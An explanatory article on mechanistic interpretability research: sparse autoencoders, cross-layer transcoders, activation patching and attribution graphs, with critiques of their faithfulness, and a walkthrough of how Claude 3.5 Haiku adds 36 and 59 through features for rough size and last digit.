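# How language models add numbers and recall facts: the internal features and circuits identified so far

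## What does it mean for a feature to compute something?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts, one piece at a time, how a text continues. Training sets its billions of internal numbers automatically, and nobody writes down the steps it follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those steps by examining the network's internals. Simple arithmetic and the recall of single facts suit this work well because the answers are short and easy to check.

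A competent language model continues "36+59=" with 95 and "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens inside models at the AI company Anthropic on nearly the same prompts, which began with "calc:" and "Fact:".

### From text to prediction

A model first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or runs of digits. Model families split numbers differently. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open GPT models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits, while Qwen models use one token per digit, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that 99 and 100 take one token each in Llama 3, but two and three tokens respectively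 in Gemma and Qwen. Llama 3.1 splits longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45, according to *IGC* (2025).

Llama 3 has to produce 95 in a single prediction. Gemma 2 outputs the 9 first, and to get it right, it has to account for the carry from 6+9 before it has output the ones digit. Both schemes work well on easy sums. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) measured 100% accuracy on its addition problems for Llama 3 8B and 98.5% for Gemma 2 9B.

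Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. This is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads add information from other token positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the information already at one position. In "36+59=" the model predicts the answer at the "=" sign, so attention has to bring information about both numbers there, and some later component has to combine it. In the basketball prompt, the model similarly has to combine "Michael" and "Jordan", because many people have each name and neither one alone identifies the sport.

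At the last position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. To convert a token's logit into a probability, the model raises e to the power of that logit and divides by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. Adding 1 to the logit of "basketball" therefore multiplies its probability relative to that of any other token by about 2.7. In the 18-layer research model that Ameisen and colleagues used, "basketball" had a probability of 65%.

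### Neurons, superposition and features

An MLP layer consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and applies a nonlinear function whose output stays near zero unless the sum is high enough. It then adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that output, to the stream. A typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated things, rather than to a single one such as basketball or numbers ending in 6. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

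The usual explanation for why single neurons are hard to interpret is superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes it in a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. According to this explanation, a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activity, and it fits in more directions than the space has dimensions by making them almost perpendicular. On a flat sheet of paper, only two arrows can be perpendicular to each other. Three arrows at 120 degrees also fit, but measuring along one of them picks up half of whatever lies along the others, with the sign reversed. In a space of thousands of dimensions the overlaps can be far smaller, and they usually do little harm because few concepts are relevant to any one token. However, each neuron then contributes to many directions, so its activity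 looks like a jumble. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues call superposition pragmatically useful but concede that it "still isn't that tested".

If directions carry the meaning, someone has to find them. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network that researchers train on the activity of a finished model. Given a residual-stream vector x, it computes the activity of each of its units as

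fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of fixed directions,

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, which pushes most units to zero on any given token. Each unit, together with the direction eᵢ it reads and the direction dᵢ it writes, is a feature, and the full set of features is a dictionary. Ideally, a feature responds to one describable property and has one describable effect, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

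Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. Dictionary size affects what counts as one feature. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

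For 82% of a random sample of these features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less with the feature, and Templeton and colleagues concluded that no neuron matched strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on a discussion forum, objects that 0.3 is enormous compared with chance, since correlations in a simulation of unrelated signals stayed below 0.02. Taken together, the features seem to be related to neurons without being copies of them. More broadly, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) still describes the efficacy of sparse autoencoders as debated.

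A transcoder is built much like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input rather than reconstructing the vector it receives. Its features therefore stand in for the neurons that compute that output. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can contribute to the outputs of several layers. Ameisen and colleagues think the word "feature" fits transcoder units better than the vectors of a sparse autoencoder, because it captures a computational role.

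A circuit is a set of components or features, with their connections, that together produce a behaviour. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) describes it as a subgraph of the model's computation with a distinct function. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) uses the Jordan prompt to illustrate why the connections matter. Even if we knew that features for the man, for sport and for basketball were all active, we still wouldn't know which of them activated which.

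### Registering a concept and performing a step

*Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. This definition covers features that register something, such as one that is active at "36" because the number ends in 6. A feature can also carry out a step of addition. For example, it might be active at the "=" sign only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and raise the scores of answers ending in 5. It then turns two properties of the input into a property of the answer. Ameisen and colleagues report features of this type in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The same distinction applies to facts. One feature might be active wherever a text is about basketball, while another responds to the name Michael Jordan and writes "basketball" into the residual stream.

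The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since detecting that 36 ends in 6 also takes a little computation. It is mainly about what someone claims a feature does, and so what evidence they need to support that claim.

Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts on which it is most active and asking a language model what those texts have in common. Such labels tend to hide what the feature computes. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, call them correlational, because they describe when a feature is active but not what changes when it is. They instead examine the direction a feature reads and the direction it writes, which may concern different things. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early-layer features write towards a coherent group of output tokens, but more than half of final-layer features do. Features that recognise particular input tokens are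 common in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the network. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found a similar shift among features that are active very often, from structural features in early layers to semantic ones and then to output-oriented ones in the last layers.

Many features show no such match to tokens. In the two Gemma 2 models that Liu and Deng examined, about a quarter of features, averaged over layers, met their criteria for a coherent group of output tokens. Some of the rest may affect attention by changing what a position attends to or how strongly later positions attend to it, which a label based on sample texts would not capture.

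To check whether the write side predicts a feature's effect on the output, they set individual features to zero, left the rest of the computation alone, and measured the change in the logit of the token that each feature appeared to favour. Across 16 sets of trials, the median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for features of matched size that favoured no coherent group of tokens. If the other logits stay the same, a change of 0.8 alters a token's odds by a factor of about two, and a change of 7.1 by a factor of more than a thousand. These features therefore affect the output, but the experiment doesn't show whether a given feature computed the token or passed along a result already computed in earlier layers.

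### The addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

An impressive label can make that gap easy to overlook. Templeton and colleagues examined computer code and found what they call an addition feature in the smallest of the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. It responds to the names of functions that add numbers. If a program defines a function "bar" to return x + y, the feature is active on "bar" where the program later calls it, but not if the function returns x * y instead. The feature is also active at the end of any function definition that implements addition.

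The feature still responds when the addition is indirect. In one program, "foo" adds, "goo" multiplies, and "bar" only calls one of the two. The feature is active on "bar" if "bar" calls "foo" and inactive if it calls "goo". A detector for plus signs would not make this distinction. The model has computed what "bar" does somewhere in the first half of the network.

Templeton and colleagues then tested whether the feature affects the output. When the model had to run code containing an addition function, the feature ranked among the ten with the strongest attributions. Attribution is a quick linear estimate of how much the next-token prediction would change if the feature were off. They also steered the model, which means holding a feature's activity at a chosen level. In their example, a function that returns x * y is called with 1 and 2. Without steering, the model gives the output as 2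 and explains that the function multiplies. With the addition feature held at five times its normal maximum, the model answers 3 and explains that the function returns the sum of its arguments.

This feature seems to mark the operation as addition, but the evidence doesn't show that it does the adding. It responds to a function's name and to the end of its definition, where there may be no numbers to add. Nothing in the reported behaviour suggests that its activity depends on whether the arguments are 1 and 2 or 36 and 59. A single feature writes along one fixed direction, with varying strength. That can indicate that the operation is addition, but it could hardly supply the right one of a hundred different sums. Other parts of the model must combine the two arguments to get 3 from 1 and 2. The changed explanation fits this reading, since under steering the model describes the function itself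 as one that adds.

The way this feature was extracted is another reason for caution. It comes from an autoencoder on the residual stream at the middle layer, so it is part of a description of the model's activity at one point. Earlier layers determined that "bar" adds, and later layers presumably compute the sum. Templeton and colleagues claim only that the feature appears to represent the function the model is performing. They compare it to a function vector, a term from earlier research for activity that carries a task and makes a model perform it when inserted into another prompt. A feature that selects addition plays a real part in the computation, but a different part from one that does the adding.

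### What a claim of function has to pass

To show that a feature performs some step, a researcher must first show that it responds to the right inputs. Templeton and colleagues test for specificity, meaning that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active. They found it harder to measure whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. Even specificity depends on how strongly the feature is active. When their best-known feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, is strongly active, the text nearly always mentions the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates by eye from the published graph that strong activity makes up under 10% of the cases in which the feature is active, and notes that the typical case has nothing to do with the bridge. A plausible defence is that strong activity matters most to the output, though weak activity may still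 serve other computations. Arithmetic features are easier to check, because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and a feature can be tested on all of them.

Changing the feature must also change the output in the way the claim predicts. A wrong answer alone is weak evidence, because damage almost anywhere upstream can cause one. If a feature supplies the final digit of 95, suppressing it should disturb the 5 and largely spare the 9. It helps to commit to the prediction beforehand, and in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) fix their labels and groupings before they measure an intervention's effect. In the printed example, raising the addition feature to five times its normal maximum turned a multiplication into the matching sum, which is the change the claim predicts. But that level is well outside the feature's normal range,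 so the result shows what the feature can cause more than what it usually does. The attribution result is better evidence of its usual role. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) described the company's steering experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet as qualitative, which seems accurate.

The feature also has to do the same job in new cases, with other numbers, wordings and formats, and ideally in other tasks that require the same step. The programs in which one function calls another are a modest test of this, and the addition feature passes it. But they are all code, so they provide no evidence about whether the feature plays any part in "36+59=" or in a word problem. Evidence of generality is even weaker for circuits that researchers find by tracing one prompt at a time. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs, and report that their method gave satisfying insight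 on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

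## How are such features found and tested?

Researchers look for the parts behind a behaviour in two main ways. Some start with the parts built into every model, such as attention heads, MLP layers and neurons, and measure which ones the behaviour depends on. Others train a dictionary of features, then trace how those features affect one another on a given prompt. In both cases, the decisive experiment is to change something inside the model and see how the output changes.

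### Patching and ablating components

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "36+59=" and "31+59=", whose answers are 95 and 90. A researcher runs the model on both and saves the activity of every component. They then run the first prompt again, but replace the output of one attention head at the "=" sign with that head's output from the second prompt. If the logit of 95 falls relative to that of 90, the head was carrying information about the first number, and the model uses that information. The choice of prompts limits what the experiment can detect. For example, a head that only registers that the text is a sum produces the same output on both prompts, so patching it changes nothing.

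A head can affect the answer directly or by supplying part of an MLP layer's input. Path patching separates these effects by changing only what one chosen component receives from another. This is possible because, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out, the residual stream at any point is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier components. The researcher can subtract the head's old output from the MLP layer's input, add the new one, and leave every other component's input unchanged.

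Each patch takes a separate run of the model. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, and testing each of them at five token positions takes 5,120 runs. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is a component's activity on the first prompt, a′ is its activity on the second, and m is the quantity of interest, such as the difference between two logits. A single backward pass through the model gives the gradient ∂m/∂a for every component at once. If patching would move a head's activity by 2 units in a direction along which m falls by 1.5 per unit, the estimate is a drop of 3. This assumes that m changes linearly with a, so the estimate fails where the model's response is nonlinear. For example, when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a tiny change in its input makes almost no difference, but a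 large change could shift its attention to another token. It makes sense to use the estimate to choose which components to patch properly.

In ablation, which needs only one prompt, the researcher removes a component's output, by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over many prompts, and measures how much worse the model does. Setting it to zero often disrupts the model more. If the output is normally far from zero, later layers receive an input unlike any in training, and the model can fail for reasons unrelated to the component's role.

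### Faithfulness, necessity and sufficiency

Suppose these experiments single out a dozen heads and three MLP layers. To see how much of the behaviour they account for, the researcher ablates everything else and computes

faithfulness = (circuit only − all ablated) / (full model − all ablated)

Suppose the intact model scores 1.0 on a set of sums, 0.84 when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and 0.2 when the circuit is ablated too. Faithfulness is then (0.84 − 0.2) / (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8, which means the circuit restores 80% of the performance that ablation destroyed.

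Faithfulness depends on the kind of ablation, so a score means little unless the method is reported with it. If a gentler method left the fully ablated model at 0.5 and the circuit still scored 0.84, faithfulness would be 0.34 / 0.5, or 0.68. Ameisen and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues, who found that such measures are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in ablation method.

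High faithfulness is evidence that a circuit is sufficient, or nearly so, for the behaviour on the tested prompts. It doesn't show that every part of the circuit contributes, since the whole model, taken as its own circuit, would score a perfect 1. To test whether a part is necessary, researchers ablate it and leave the rest of the model working. If performance collapses, the part was necessary. But a part may have contributed to the behaviour even if performance holds up without it, because other parts can take over.

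In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had to interfere with roughly 3–10% of the attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku to change one answer. When they prevented the remaining heads from changing where they attended, they needed to interfere with fewer than half as many. They suspect that heads in later layers compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

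Researchers also train probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a model's activity. Suppose a probe at the "=" sign predicts with 99% accuracy whether the first number is a perfect square. That shows the information is present there, but it is no reason to think the model uses it to add. If the first number is 36, attention may have copied a vector for 36 to that position, along with many properties of 36 that later layers don't use. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activity along the direction the probe reads and find that the output changes accordingly.

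A good probe score can also mislead about what a unit responds to. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested how well neurons detect 1,500 particular two-word phrases. The neurons scored 0.988 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. But the text that activated each chosen neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase that neuron was chosen to detect.

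### Training a stand-in for the MLP layers

Patching and ablation can show that an MLP layer matters for addition, but not what the layer does with 36 and 59. For that, Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). At layer ℓ, its features read the residual stream x(ℓ):

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

The rows of the encoder matrix E(ℓ) are the directions that the features read. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The transcoder then estimates the output of the MLP layer at ℓ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

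ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over k = 1, …, ℓ

A feature in layer 3 therefore has a separate decoder vector, its column of D, for layer 3 and for every layer after it. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ)

where y(ℓ) is the real MLP output, dᵢ joins all the decoder vectors of feature i, and λ and c are settings that the researcher chooses. The second term does the same job as the penalty in a sparse autoencoder, but the tanh function levels off at 1, so once a feature is clearly active, further activity costs almost nothing. The penalty thus comes close to counting active features.

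The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest had 30 million features, 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

CLT features write to many layers, which makes the resulting graphs simpler because models often repeat or amplify the same information layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it may omit part of the model's computation. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers, and the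 CLT graph would not show this even if it happens in the original model.

Swapping a model's MLP layers for the transcoder's estimates produces a replacement model, in which an error in one layer distorts the input to the next. The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

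Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version, called the local replacement model, for each prompt they study. They fix the attention patterns (how much each position attends to each other position) and the scaling factors that normalise the residual stream at their values from the original run. At every layer and position, they also add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features describe the model correctly.

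### Drawing and pruning the graph

An attribution graph maps this corrected model on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error corrections and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

e(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activity and w(s→t) is the virtual weight between the two features. The virtual weight measures how far the source's decoder vectors, carried forward by the residual stream and the fixed attention heads, line up with the direction that the target reads. A source with activity 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to its target. If the target's other inputs add up to −0.5, its total input is 1.5, and it is active if its threshold is lower than that. This simple addition works only because Ameisen and colleagues have fixed the attention patterns and the normalisation.

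The edges can run into the millions even for a short prompt, so the next step is pruning. The procedure takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Writing M for the table of these shares, the total influence of each node on each other node is

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

The powers of M give the influence carried by paths of one, two, three and more steps. If feature B supplies 60% of the input to the answer and feature A supplies 50% of the input to B, then A's influence on the answer through B is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

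Hundreds of nodes can remain, so a person groups the ones that play the same role into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues use the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three features respond to "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, and all three features lead to the same later features, so they form one supernode. A separate supernode promotes answers beginning with "DA", and so on up to the whole acronym.

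### Testing the graph in the original model

The graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues test it by changing features in the original model, using a method they call constrained patching. They choose a group of features and a range of layers, and usually reverse the features' activity rather than setting it to zero. They compute how this changes the MLP outputs within the range, hold those outputs at the new values, and let the later layers respond. Adding a feature's vectors afresh at each layer could count its effect twice, because its contribution at layer 2 may help produce the activity at layer 3.

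In the acronym example, reversing the "Digital" features suppressed the features for answers starting with D, as expected from the graph. Reversing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features suppressed the features for "DA".

Some of these confirmations are almost guaranteed. With attention fixed, the weights that define the edge between two features also largely determine the direct effect of one on the other. If a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the answer's logit, then suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B. Only the predicted effects on C and on the answer are likely to fail. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

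Researchers also have a lot of freedom in how they run these experiments. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several layer ranges and report the one with the largest effect, and some groups of features need much stronger suppression than others. In the acronym graph, reversing the activity of a group that promotes an A as the second letter had little effect, and the effect became clear only at five times that strength. They attribute this partly to the group having only one feature. That may well be right, but a test is more lenient when researchers can adjust the strength and layer range than when both are fixed in advance.

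### How accurate the graphs are

To avoid choosing favourable cases, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, using a fixed range of layers, and recorded the change in each later feature. They then compared these changes with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order. The graphs are therefore a decent but far from exact guide to which features affect which.

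When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, with larger errors in the size of the effects than in their direction. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse. A claim that a feature affects its neighbour is therefore better supported than a claim about a long chain of steps, unless someone has tested the chain itself. Lindsey and colleagues also got a satisfying graph for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

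Later papers report higher figures, but they measure different things. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes open software for training these transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The replacement score is the share of the influence from prompt to output that passes through features without relying on error corrections. Completeness gives partial credit for each node whose inputs come mostly from features. One of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness of 0.80. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original on 98.7% of tokens in prompts from the narrow task it studied. For general text, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives the figure of about 50%.

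### Frozen attention

The graphs take attention patterns as given, so they show what a head carried from one position to another but not why it attended there. For some prompts, this leaves out the whole computation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". To do this, the model had to find the name that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph correctly traces the answer to the earlier word "Sally" but doesn't show how the model found it.

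Kamath and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original method, extended it to explain why an attention head attends to a particular position. A head's attention score is x_q · W x_k, where x_q is the residual stream at the attending position, x_k is the stream at the position that may receive attention, and W is a fixed matrix for that head. If x_q and x_k are each sums of features, multiplying out the expression gives one term for every pair of features, one from each position, plus terms for biases and errors. The largest terms show which pairs made the head attend. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, so they can identify the heads worth examining.

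In the "Aunt Sally" case, the relevant heads seem to attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name on the word "Sally", but only in these heads' computation of where to attend. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical names of aunts.

In one example from Kamath and colleagues, Haiku answers yes when asked whether 18+5=23 and no when asked whether 18+6=23. Certain attention heads attend from "23" to the second number when the statement is correct, and others do so when it is wrong. The model seems to detect that 18 and 23 are 5 apart and check this against the second number, and the researchers saw no clear sign that it first worked out the sum. The same heads distinguish "The color of a banana is yellow" from the same statement with "red". Replacing a yellow feature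 with a red one in the heads' input flipped the answer from yes to no. For the sum, Kamath and colleagues report attention patterns and attributions but no such intervention, so that account is less secure.

This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. Positions compete for a head's attention, and the method explains each position's score without automatically showing why the head attended to one position more than another. To keep the number of possible paths through the heads manageable, Kamath and colleagues build these graphs from sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so effects through MLP layers are no longer linear. An explanation of an MLP step may therefore hold only very close to the prompt studied.

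### Manual grouping and missing pieces

The simplified diagrams in published case studies depend on human judgement about which features belong together. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically but found no method that covered all the cases they needed. They also chose not to measure how much of the behaviour a finished diagram accounts for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that mark the prompt as a maths problem. These diagrams therefore have no score comparable to the 0.8 in the faithfulness example.

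*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) offers a partial remedy. Its software keeps only the most influential features, typically 200–700 out of 600–5,000, and groups them automatically. It then compares interventions on a labelled group with interventions on a random set that has the same number of features in each layer. This control is useful whether people or software do the grouping, because if the random set changed the answer just as much, the result would not support the label.

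The error corrections are harder to deal with, because they feed into later features but the graph does not show where they come from. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what makes Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are errors. Kamath and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to find out how Haiku recognises the right option in a multiple-choice question. The errors are at least visible in the graph, so a reader can see where an explanation breaks off. Short sums and well-known facts are also much closer to ordinary text than scrambled capitals are, so the transcoder should handle them better.

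### Does the transcoder work the way the model does?

Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error might reach the right outputs by a different mechanism from the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that interventions reduce this worry but don't remove it, because the effect appears in the original model while the manipulated features belong to the transcoder. One check is to run the method on a mechanism that researchers already understand.

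Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes such a check in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 how GPT-2 Small continues sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a plausible later year. Certain neurons lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of years after it. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small. The CLT reached 59% token accuracy with 79 features active per token. Goodfire then traced the 1711 prompt and measured how the most influential features affected every possible answer for every starting year.

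The match was partial. Several features did promote later years, but the strongest hardly depended on the starting year and promoted 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another feature contributed only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11, more like entries in a table than a general comparison. Goodfire also found a feature that promoted even years after odd ones, which had no clear counterpart in the earlier work, and a fairly influential feature that promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

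The set-up may explain part of the mismatch. Goodfire selected its features from the single prompt with 1711, which favours features specialised for years near 11, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined many prompts. Goodfire also measured each feature's direct contribution separately, but narrow features could still produce a general comparison together. Even so, someone with only this graph would probably not have found the known mechanism.

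Shabalin and Piotrowski's evaluation gives a more basic reason to doubt whether most transcoder features correspond to anything in the model. They examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many important features are near copies of single neurons, with almost the same input and output directions. In late layers, these copies are a small share of the transcoder's features but account for over half of all feature activity.

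Shabalin and Piotrowski compared a transcoder's mechanism with that of the real MLP layer by measuring how the output of each responds to the same small changes in input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. The features that copy individual neurons scored about 0.3 on their own, while all the other features together scored only about 0.05. The neuron copies were also more stable across training runs. When they trained two transcoders with a million features each, identical except for their random starting values, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and roughly half of those were neuron copies.

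This conflicts with the usual argument for transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders beat neurons on every measure they tried when they set weak neuron activity to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced that result in Gemma 3 4B. But when they trained a single linear correction on the output of the strongest neurons, the neurons predicted the model's behaviour better than the transcoders did. The transcoders still reconstructed the MLP output more closely, so some of what they reconstruct apparently has little effect on behaviour. Transcoders also picked out specific concepts far better than neurons. For 75.6% of the two-word phrases in the probe experiment, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase.

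Most of this evidence concerns single-layer transcoders. For cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), Shabalin and Piotrowski have only a preliminary result from two small models, where the features that write most across layers resemble neurons least. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections may not be faithful to the original model. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one proposed remedy, which penalises a transcoder during training whenever its response to small input changes differs from that of the original layer.

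The findings on arithmetic hold up fairly well in this evaluation. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found copies of these neurons in three open transcoders, with similar responses across pairs of numbers. Removing the copies' contributions cut the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, while the less neuron-like features in the same transcoders had no strong effect.

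## How does Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59?

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder and an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=". In their account, some features estimate the size of the sum while others work out its last digit, and together these single out 95. The model has a single token for 95, so it has to produce both digits in one prediction, whereas most people learn at school to add from right to left, writing the 5 and carrying the 1 before they add the tens.

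Haiku correctly answers all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and it doesn't need the "calc:" prefix. The 18-layer research model does much better with the prefix, so Ameisen and colleagues used the prefix for both models. The research model gets 98.6% of the sums right. Its families of features are similar to Haiku's but less precise, which may explain some of its mistakes.

### Operand plots

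To find out what a feature responds to, Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums and recorded the feature's activity at the "=" sign. They plotted the results on a 100 by 100 grid, called an operand plot, with the first number along one axis and the second along the other.

The pattern's shape indicates what the feature depends on. Sums with the same answer lie on one diagonal, so a feature that depends on the answer produces a diagonal pattern. A feature for sums of exactly 95 would produce a single line from 0+95 to 95+0. A feature for sums ending in 5 produces parallel lines ten squares apart, and a feature for sums near 92 produces a thick diagonal band.

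Horizontal or vertical stripes mean that the feature depends on only one of the two numbers. A feature that responds whenever the second number is near 57 produces one wide stripe, while one that responds whenever that number ends in 9 produces ten thin stripes. Some features respond when either number meets the condition, so their plots have stripes in both directions.

A regular grid of dots means that both numbers must meet a condition for the feature to be active. A feature that is active only when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9 produces 100 dots, since ten numbers in the range end in 6 and ten end in 9. Ameisen and colleagues call this a lookup-table feature because it works like one entry in a table of sums. A less precise lookup feature, for a number near 36 plus a number near 60, produces a single blurred patch.

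Ameisen and colleagues used these plots to correct several of their own labels. Judging from sample texts alone, they had taken the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to be a feature for sums ending in 5. The mistake is easy to make because the next number in the text ends in 5 either way. The operand plot makes the difference clear, since 1,000 of the 10,000 sums end in 5, and most of them, such as 47+28, don't add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if labels go wrong this often in arithmetic, they are probably much less reliable for vaguer subjects, such as the many kinds of refusal.

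Not every feature fits one of these types. Some are active at the "=" sign on most of the 10,000 prompts. Others, which have less influence on the answer, have irregular plots that look like mixtures. Ameisen and colleagues also plotted how strongly each feature directly raises or lowers the score of each possible answer, which let them compare what the feature responds to with what it promotes.

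### Rough size and last digit

The graph for 36+59 begins with separate features at "36" for the exact number, its last digit and its approximate size, and similar features at "59". The last-digit feature at "36" is also active on "six" and "June", so it is apparently not limited to written digits. Attention then copies the information about both numbers to the "=" sign, where most of the computation takes place.

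For the last digit, a feature for numbers ending in 9 activates one for adding a number ending in 9, which feeds the lookup feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". That lookup feature activates a feature for sums ending in 5. For the rough size, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds the lookup feature for "near 36 plus near 60", which activates a feature for sums near 92. Ameisen and colleagues also show a third, coarser path, with a lookup feature for roughly 40 plus roughly 50. They chose the labels by hand, and the numbers in them mark the approximate centre of a broad response, so "near 36 plus near 60" can lead to "near 92".

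A rough size and a last digit are enough to determine the sum because any ten consecutive whole numbers contain exactly one that ends in 5. If the sum lies between 88 and 97 and ends in 5, it must be 95. The model needs the number ending in 5 that is closest to its estimate, which is 95 for an estimate of 92. An estimate of 89 would have led to 85, so the estimate has to be within 5 of the true answer.

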